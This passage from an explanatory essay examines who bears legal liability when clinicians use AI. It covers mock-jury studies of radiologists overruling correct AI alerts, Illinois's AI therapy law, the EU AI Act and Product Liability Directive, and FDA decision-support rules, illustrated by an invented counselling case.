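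An employer who bought the software to save two and a half minutes will be reluctant to limit how many cases a professional handles an hour, which is a good reason to set the limit before buying the software. No trial seems to have compared different limits in real clinics or schools, so nobody knows how many cases an hour are too many. The limit would probably be lower for children's prescriptions than for appointment reminders.

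## Whom mock jurors blame when a doctor overrules a correct AI

A doctor who resists automation bias can still make the opposite mistake and dismiss an AI that is right. If the patient then sues, the AI's alert is in the record and the jury will probably hear about it. A team led by Brown University researchers has run two experiments on how much this evidence hurts the doctor's defence, both in radiology, where AI is already common.

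### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

For the first experiment, published in 2025, 1,334 US adults read a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist. In the version that 652 of them read, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. The other 682 read about a missed lung cancer and a patient who died. Each case had five variants, assigned at random. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

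| What the participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient or family, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

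The share of mock jurors siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI, and about 14 points higher when it had found the cancer. When the AI had missed the same thing as the radiologist, the share was not significantly lower than with no AI. Michael Bernstein, the psychologist who led the study, suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

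Radiologists wouldn't necessarily lose fewer lawsuits by giving up AI, because it also prevents some misses. Suppose 100 patients with missed bleeds sue radiologists who work without AI, and 56.3 of them win. Even if the AI had flagged every bleed that radiologists still missed, they would lose no more cases than before as long as the number of misses fell to

100 × (56.3 ÷ 72.9) ≈ 77.

An AI that prevents more than about 23 of every 100 misses would leave radiologists better off overall, though a radiologist who wrongly overruled it would still be worse off.

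Telling participants the AI's error rates made them much more lenient in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the same information shifted the results by only 6 or 7 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people reading each variant.

A defence lawyer would want the jury to hear these error rates, but they are easy to misread. If half of an AI's alerts are false, the other half are true. An even chance of a bleed is an excellent reason to look again before a stroke patient receives t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can make bleeding worse. The rates also don't show how good the AI is, because they depend on how many patients have a bleed. These two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 scans, fit both rates:

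| | Few bleeds | More bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a bleed | 20 | 108 |
| Alerts | 20, of which 10 are right | 200, of which 100 are right |
| Scans the AI clears | 980, of which 10 show a bleed | 800, of which 8 show a bleed |
| Share of bleeds the AI finds | 50% | 93% |

Jurors would also need the last row. If an AI misses half of all bleeds, its failure to detect one is weak evidence in defense of a radiologist who missed it too.

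### Reading the scan twice

The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects how mock jurors assign blame. In the scenario, a 50-year-old came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the alert. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after seeing the alert.

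In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of the 142 people who read about a single reading (nearly 75 percent) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care. Of the 140 who read about two readings, 74 (53 percent) did. By these counts, people were 41 percent more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, not "almost 50%" as reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The gap is still large and unlikely to be due to chance.

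Fewer mock jurors found fault with the radiologist who read the scan twice, even though that radiologist was wrong both times. The jurors may have seen the first reading as proof that the radiologist had done the job properly and hadn't just dismissed the alert, but the researchers didn't ask for their reasons. The researchers also changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist had formed a view before seeing the AI's, so we can't tell whether a second look after the alert would have reduced blame as much.

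The study measured blame but did not test whether reading a scan twice makes patients safer. A radiologist who glanced at the scan for five seconds before opening the AI's result could truthfully tell a jury that they had read it twice. Bernstein told AJMC in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and that each practice has to weigh the time against the legal protection. If hospitals adopt double reading for legal protection, they should also check that it catches more bleeds.

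### How far a mock jury predicts a real one

Researchers use invented cases because most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest take years. Random assignment also lets them measure the effect of changing a single fact, which is impossible in a real trial. The results are good evidence that a correct alert makes a radiologist look worse to ordinary people. A hospital's lawyers could reasonably consider that when deciding whether to settle.

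The percentages do not reliably predict how often radiologists would lose in court. Participants read a short summary alone and answered one question. Real jurors hear experts for each side, watch the doctor testify, and argue the case with one another before reaching a verdict. AJMC (2026) lists among the second study's limits that it cannot predict real outcomes. It adds that nobody knows whether double reading helps a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

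Participants in both studies judged only the radiologist, not the hospital or the software company. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The patient with the bleed was 50 years old, and jurors might judge a doctor more severely if the patient were a child.

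### Is it safer to follow the AI?

Another experiment tested cases where the AI recommends a treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, first ran it with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated it in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the scenario, a doctor treats Ella, who has ovarian cancer, after an AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and Ella is worse off in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

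| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups gave their lowest ratings to the doctor who rejected the standard dose, but that doctor went against both the AI and normal practice, so the AI doesn't explain the whole difference. The last two rows are more informative, because lawyers had worried that doctors would avoid an AI's unusual advice when normal practice is their best defence. Participants thought it about equally reasonable to follow the unusual advice and to reject it in favour of the standard dose, even though Ella was harmed either way. The German doctors were a small group from four university hospitals, so they may not represent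 the experts whom courts appoint.

In the radiology results, jurors were much less sympathetic to a radiologist who overruled a correct alarm from the AI, but agreeing with a mistaken all-clear gave the radiologist no significant protection unless jurors heard the AI's error rate. This suggests that doctors feel more pressure from an AI's alarms than from its reassurance, so a doctor who wants to avoid blame will tend to act on every alarm.

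This can be bad for patients. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 100 bleed alerts and is right about 97 of them. Overruling all 100 would leave three missed bleeds and, if all three patients sued and juries voted like the participants, about two lost cases. Accepting all 100 would mean no missed bleeds, but 97 stroke patients would lose time, and perhaps their chance of t-PA, while doctors ruled out bleeding that wasn't there. For the patients as a group, it would be better to overrule the alerts if

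harm from one missed bleed < 97/3 ≈ 32 times the harm from one needless delay.

A radiologist worried about lawsuits would give little weight to delays caused by false alerts. A patient who recovers badly after a delay may never connect it with a false alert, and the radiologist can cite the alert as a reason for caution. When the alert is for a suspected cancer, the harm is more often a needless scan or biopsy and weeks of worry. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he fears this kind of defensive medicine will increase.

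A hospital's own rules can increase the pressure on clinicians to agree with an AI. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes how one Shenzhen hospital assigns liability. A clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, a panel from the hospital, the developer and outside experts decides how to share the liability. Clinicians can't know in advance which recommendations are correct, so agreeing is safer because they would share the liability for a mistake.

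English law is fairer in principle. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors are liable for unreasonable choices, not for every choice that turns out wrong. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that an AI's better average record does not by itself oblige a doctor to defer, because the doctor must be able to understand its advice and weigh it for the particular patient. But *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that as more doctors come to rely on a tool, ignoring it could start to look unreasonable.

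### What an injured patient must prove

The mock jurors considered only one part of a negligence claim. Suppose Paul, a stroke patient in the United States, suffers brain damage after a radiologist misses a bleed. He must prove four things:

- **Duty:** the radiologist owed him proper care. This is easy, because the radiologist was reading his scan.
- **Breach:** a reasonably careful radiologist would not have missed the bleed, or would have looked again after the alert.
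- **Causation:** spotting the bleed would have prevented the damage. If the bleed would have injured him just as badly without t-PA, this part fails.
- **Harm:** he suffered an actual injury, such as losing his speech.

If the hospital employs the radiologist, Paul can usually sue it for the radiologist's negligence. He can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it never tested the AI on its own patients or because it gave radiologists too little time to consider alerts. He would have to show that a careful hospital would have acted differently and that this would have prevented his injury.

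In a product claim, Paul could argue that the software's design was defective, that the company tested it poorly, or that the company failed to warn doctors of a known weakness, such as poor results on older scanners. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* describes all three arguments. In each, he must link the fault to his injury. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told The Guardian (2025) that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused a bad outcome. The companies and hospitals they sue may also blame one another, and may already have signed contracts that shift the cost between them.

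If the AI correctly flagged Paul's bleed, he has almost no product liability claim, because the software worked. The better the AI performs, the more his case depends on the conduct of the person who overruled it. If the AI missed the bleed, he could sue the company, but he would have to show that a defect caused the miss, because even a well-designed AI misses some bleeds.

Like the mother in Nairobi, Paul may never learn about the alert. Berz notes that English courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose records under its control. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to store every alert along with the doctor's response.

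### The first real cases

Court decisions on clinical AI are still scarce. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case that Alabama's Supreme Court decided in 2023, over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A company that can protect itself this way has less reason to ask whether doctors can detect the tool's mistakes. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are now concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does.

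In China, *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* examined 17 disputes over AI that diagnoses children's illnesses. It traced seven to flaws in the algorithm and seven to misuse by hospitals or doctors, and judged that the wrong party had been held liable in 11. The study gives conflicting counts of how many disputes involved a misdiagnosis, so its percentages deserve little weight.

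### Keeping the doctor answerable

The best argument for keeping the clinician responsible is that only the clinician meets the patient. A doctor can notice that a child looks sicker than the record suggests and refuse to act on the AI's advice. Patients also want a specific person to be responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. If a hospital, a software company and a data supplier each held a share of the responsibility, the parents of an injured child might spend years finding out whom to ask.

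In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that this means asking doctors to guarantee the safety of systems they can't properly check. For example, an endocrinologist might judge from an ultrasound that a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's view could lead to a needless biopsy. Overruling it means extra paperwork and reassurance, and a possible lawsuit if the lump is cancer. Doctors already short of time would face this choice repeatedly, and responsibility for safety would shift from developers to doctors.

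Making doctors responsible doesn't seem to make them more accurate either. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* tested this with 96 doctors in China. Each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then change their answer. The groups differed in what they read on screen about responsibility.

| What the doctors read | Correct final diagnoses |
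|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers are equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

The drop in the third row could be chance, although those doctors' confidence also predicted their accuracy much less well. With 24 doctors per group and no real patients or lawsuits, the experiment can't show how real liability would affect doctors. But it suggests that a well-timed reminder may help more than a general threat of blame, at least until alert fatigue sets in.

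Being accountable is different from being liable, so the BMJ article and the patient in the prostate study could both be right. Paul needs a doctor to explain to him why the alert didn't change the diagnosis, but he doesn't need that doctor to pay for a software fault or a rota that allowed 20 seconds per scan. Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A radiologist who had all four and ignored a clear alert should be liable. One who lacked them should have to explain the decision, but someone else should usually be liable.

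### Moving liability to the hospital or the developer

A hospital chooses the AI, decides whether radiologists read scans once or twice, sets how many they read in an hour, and can track how often the tool is wrong. If the hospital had to pay when its system failed, it would have a strong reason to fix the workload and monitor the tool. Berz similarly argues that doctors should have a duty to use an AI only after their institution has validated it and given them enough information to judge its advice.

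Hospitals object that they can't inspect how the software works. A small clinic may see too few patients to notice that an AI misses one bleed in ten. A hospital that expects to pay could also order its doctors to obey every alert, which would recreate the incentive problem.

The developer knows how it built and tested the AI, and can correct a fault for every hospital at once. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, argues that whoever is best able to understand and prevent a risk should be responsible for it (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield physicians when an AI used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose how well their products perform. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular AI, the AMA would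 make that organisation or the vendor responsible for harmful errors.

The AMA represents the doctors its liability shield would protect, but its argument is strong when a doctor can't verify what went into an AI's recommendation, such as an out-of-date diagnosis in the record. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA has also criticised indemnification clauses, in which a hospital may promise to cover a developer's legal costs. If a patient then won a case against the developer, the hospital would still pay, and the developer would have little reason to improve the product.

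A broad liability shield would go too far if it protected a doctor who accepted an obviously absurd recommendation from an AI. It also wouldn't help the radiologists in the mock trials, who overruled an AI that was right.

Developers also have reasons to resist, since they can't control whether a hospital trains its staff or uses the AI on patients it was never meant for. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that health systems and AI companies are in a standoff over who will be responsible for AI agents, which act with less supervision. He said the healthcare provider is still liable in most states.

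### Letting liability follow control

A comment in *Nature* in July 2026 proposes that liability should depend on the AI's role. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* develops a similar idea with four levels of AI, in which the physician's share of responsibility rises with the control they keep over the decision and falls as the AI becomes harder to understand. For software that only displays facts, such as a sharper image, the physician remains fully responsible for what the patient learns.

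This would treat the earlier cases sensibly. A clinician at Penda who writes the plan and then sees a warning keeps most of the control, while a Utah doctor whose name is on a renewal they never saw has none. It would also prevent developers from limiting their liability by selling software as advice when in practice it makes the decision.

An AI's official role may not match its real one. A radiologist with ten minutes to read a scan can treat an alert as advice, but for one with ten seconds the same alert is close to an order. A hospital could still describe both radiologists as fully in control. If liability is to follow control, a court would have to look at what the radiologist could actually have done, given how many scans were waiting, how long this one was open, and whether anyone senior was available to give a second opinion. Hospitals already hold most of those records, and patients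 will need a legal right to see them.

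## Laws that assign responsibility for AI-assisted care and teaching

Courts usually don't consider what a professional could have done until someone has been hurt, but some lawmakers have started to set out duties in advance. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals. The European Union puts duties on both the company that supplies a risky AI and the organisation that uses it. US federal law exempts some medical software from review if a professional can check the basis of its advice.

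An invented case shows how these laws differ. Sofia, who is 15, gets counselling by text message from Daniel Keller, a licensed counsellor. He works for an online service whose AI drafts each reply for him to approve. One evening Sofia writes that she has given her guitar and her cat to a friend. Giving away treasured things can be a warning sign of suicide, but the AI's draft praises her generosity. Keller has a dozen chats open and approves the draft after eight seconds. That night Sofia tries to kill herself and survives with lasting injuries.

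### Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through an AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. (Utah did almost the opposite when it waived its licensing rules for Doctronic.) Professionals may use AI within these limits:

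| What the AI does | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| Books appointments, handles billing, drafts messages about logistics | Yes |
| Writes up therapy notes | Yes, with written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
| Recommends treatment or writes a treatment plan | Only if the professional reviews and approves it |
| Makes therapeutic decisions on its own | No |
| Communicates directly with clients as part of therapy | No |
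| Detects emotions or mental states | No |

Consent is valid only if the client has first been told in writing that the professional will use AI and for what purpose. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. A legally authorised representative can consent instead, but the Act doesn't specify when a 15-year-old needs one.

It is unclear whether Keller may use an AI that only drafts replies. He could argue that he is the one communicating with Sofia, and that the Act lets an AI recommend treatment if a professional approves it. But the Act limits professionals to administrative and "supplementary" uses of AI. Supplementary tasks can't involve therapeutic communication, which includes offering emotional support, and administrative drafting can't include therapeutic advice. Reading these limits as a ban on AI-drafted replies seems to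 fit the text better, so Keller was probably already breaking the law before Sofia mentioned her guitar.

Worse, the ban on detecting mental states could also have made it illegal for the software to warn Keller that Sofia might be suicidal, even though he would still have decided what to do. Legislators may have worried that an AI would misread people. That is a good reason to stop it from diagnosing them, but a much weaker reason to stop it from alerting a trained counsellor. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), IDFPR, the department that enforces the Act, presented it as protecting vulnerable children and the jobs of the state's therapists.

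For any permitted use, the professional must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use", which gives clients one person to question. But the Act may leave Keller in a moral crumple zone, because its limits on using AI bind only the licensed professional. The service that gave Keller a dozen chats could say that a licensed person conducted the therapy, as the Act requires, and the software company could say that it never offered therapy to the public.

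The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The money goes to the state, and the Act gives Sofia no compensation. Whether $10,000 deters a company that illegally offers AI therapy depends on how the state counts violations. Suppose the company earns $5 from each session. If every session is a violation, the largest fine outweighs the profit once the state penalises more than

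5 ÷ 10,000 = 1 session in 2,000.

If the whole service counts as one violation, the company earns the fine back after 2,000 sessions.

The department can investigate any suspected violation, according to IDFPR (2025). Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that in practice the department relies on complaints from the public, and that the provider of one therapy app, Ash, has blocked users in Illinois. No fine appears to have become public. Complaints are a poor way to find cases like Sofia's, because a client who thinks her counsellor wrote every message has no reason to complain.

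The Act also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A company that never calls its chatbot therapy might try to use this exemption, even if the chatbot comforts a teenager every night. That teenager would have less protection than Sofia, who had a counsellor.

### The EU gives duties to the supplier and the user

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, puts its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the supplier's duty to make human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

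- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it safely.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They couldn't find out why legislators chose this one and left out others, such as the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

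The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisation using the system. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents immediately, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months.

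A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

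| High-risk use | Duties begin |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets into a school or university | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing what pupils have learned, including to steer their teaching | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting cheating in exams | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding for a public authority who is eligible for healthcare | 2 December 2027 |
| Acting as, or as a safety component of, a medical device that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

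Small differences in a system's purpose can change whether it is classified as high-risk. According to the European Commission, an AI that invites people to have a mammogram is high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible for the screening, but an AI that only identifies people who need preventive care is not. An AI tutor that tests pupils and uses the results to choose their next lesson would probably be high-risk too, while one that only explains fractions might not be.

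The supplier of a system with a listed use can also decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only checks a person's finished work. Laux and Ruschemeier object that even a system meant only to support people can cause automation bias. No authority has to review the supplier's decision before the system goes on sale.

The postponement may last much longer than the table shows. A supplier that lawfully sells a system before the duties begin can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it makes a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which should cover many state schools and public hospitals, but a private clinic could keep using an older system indefinitely.

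The Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the supplier's duties, including those in Article 14, where product-safety law already gives equal protection. It softened the duty to train staff, so suppliers and users of any AI must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of it but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Whether these rules would help Sofia depends largely on how the supplier describes its product. If it markets the software as a treatment for depression, the software is probably a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk from August 2028. If it markets the software as a writing assistant for counsellors, the software probably doesn't count as high-risk by either route, and the main remaining duty is the weak one about staff training.

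If the software is high-risk, the supplier would have to show that Keller could understand its limits and override it. The counselling service would have to show that he had enough training, authority and support. As an employee, Keller has no duties under Articles 14 and 26, though a self-employed counsellor would have a user's duties. These rules put responsibility on the companies that can change the software and the workload. Larger companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Sofia receives none of that money.

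### Suing the software's maker in Europe

Sofia could seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the English statute that Lawton and colleagues examined, the directive makes clear that software is a product, with or without hardware. Sofia would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the company was careless. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as well as physical injury.

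The directive makes each step of the proof easier:

- Once Sofia has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results.
- If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the software was defective. It does the same if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
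- If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, Sofia need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In Sofia's case it might add that a badly judged sentence is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. That argument seems weak, because her claim would be about the software that produced the sentence.

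A breach of the AI Act could help Sofia prove a defect, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems are mandatory safety rules. But those rules take effect later than the directive, by about 12 months for the listed uses and about 20 months for medical devices. Until then, she would have to rely on other safety laws or on the remaining presumptions.

Under the directive, the company also owes Sofia full compensation if a defect in the software and Keller's careless approval both caused the injury, though the company may be able to recover part of that from him or his employer. The company cannot exclude its liability to her by contract, so a licence like the Alabama developer's would not protect it.

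Sofia would still have to show that the software was defective, and one missed warning sign may not be enough. If human counsellors often miss the same sign, a court might decide that people weren't entitled to expect more from the software. The missed sign would be stronger evidence if the maker had never tested the software on messages from suicidal teenagers.

### The US test of independent review

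US federal law treats much medical software as a device, which often needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission before sale. Since 2016 it has exempted software that meets four conditions, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a treatment guideline.
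3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition matters most for responsibility. The FDA recommends meeting it with a plain-language explanation of what information the software uses, how its makers developed it and how well it worked in tests. The software should also show what is missing from the patient's record. In one of the agency's examples, a program searches clinical studies to rank treatments for depression. It fails the condition, and so remains a device, because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. Another program, which learned from 100,000 cases, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It also fails because the doctor can't see what influenced the advice.

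Software for urgent decisions also fails the test, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning, and automation bias increases under time pressure. So an AI that alerts staff to possible sepsis is a device, and the AI that monitored Maya's oxygen level in the hospital example would be one too. The agency doesn't intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from a few ordinary facts, but it would regulate one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

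The AI that drafts Sofia's replies would probably fail the test if its maker intends it to treat mental illness, because it gives Keller one finished reply with no reasons. A better version could offer several replies, quote the messages it relied on and flag missing information. That version might pass for a message about exam stress but would fail for one that could signal suicide, because the decision is urgent, and nobody can know in advance which message that will be. A maker could try to avoid the test by selling the software for general emotional support instead of treatment, much as it could in Europe.

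This exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or caregivers directly, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products.

The test determines whether the maker must answer to the FDA. State negligence law governs who pays Sofia, but the test could affect that case too. A maker that explains its software's advice may avoid the agency's review, while a professional who could have read the explanation has less excuse for following bad advice. That would be fair if explanations reliably helped people catch mistakes, but the first Pakistani trial suggests that they don't.

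### Who would answer for Sofia's injury?

| Law | Keller | The counselling service | The software maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Full responsibility, and a fine if drafting is illegal | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| EU AI Act, if the software is high-risk | Nothing, as an employee | A fine if he lacked training, authority or support | A fine if he couldn't oversee the software properly |
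| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing directly | Usually nothing | Compensation if a defect caused the injury |
| US medical-device law | Nothing | Usually nothing | Action by the FDA if it sold the software without a permission it needed |

Sofia might also sue any of them for negligence. Of the four laws, only the directive would entitle her to compensation, and only the AI Act puts much pressure on the service that gave Keller a dozen chats.

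Illinois's approach is the easiest to apply. An inspector can tell whether an AI is writing to clients, but would need an expert to judge whether a counsellor's oversight was effective. A ban also protects Sofia before anything goes wrong. But it removes useful tools along with dangerous ones, and the counsellor is held responsible for mistakes made likely by the workload the employer set.

### Is oversight worth anything without time?

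A law can require a professional to review an AI's work without ensuring that the professional can do so. Illinois requires review and approval of treatment plans but sets no minimum time for either. Article 26 requires authority and support but doesn't mention time, and leaves employers free to organise their own resources. The FDA does consider time, but in its examples of non-urgent decisions it assumes the professional has enough.

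Laux and Ruschemeier add that the AI Act gives the wrong party the duty to make people aware of automation bias. Only the supplier has that duty explicitly, but the bias depends partly on workload, tiredness and training, which the employer controls. A supplier might only display a notice, or it could fill the screen with warnings that the output may be wrong, which would lead some people to reject good advice and give others alert fatigue.

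The duty is also hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision seldom proves automation bias, because Keller might have missed the warning sign without any AI. A court would probably need an expert to examine how he worked.

These objections apply most strongly to the Illinois law, because it makes the counsellor fully responsible without requiring anything of the employer. They apply less to the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that its text already requires effective oversight, and that employers can plausibly be held to the duty on automation bias wherever they control the causes. The "necessary support" in the Act would naturally include enough time. A counsellor who refused to approve drafts in eight seconds could then point to a legal duty that the employer was breaking.

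Setting one minimum time for every message would be a mistake, because "See you on Thursday" needs only a glance. Regulators could instead compare the time stamps in the logs with the length of the text. If Sofia's message had 120 words and the draft 80, an adult reading 240 words a minute would need

200 ÷ 240 × 60 = 50 seconds

just to read them once. An approval after eight seconds is then good evidence that nobody reviewed the draft. At 50 seconds each, Keller could read at most 72 such exchanges an hour, with no time to think. If his employer's rota assumed 200, most of the blame should move to the employer.

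This check works only if the logs still exist. The directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue, but Article 26 lets the service delete its logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them. For software used with children, the minimum retention period should be at least as long as the time a child has to bring a claim.
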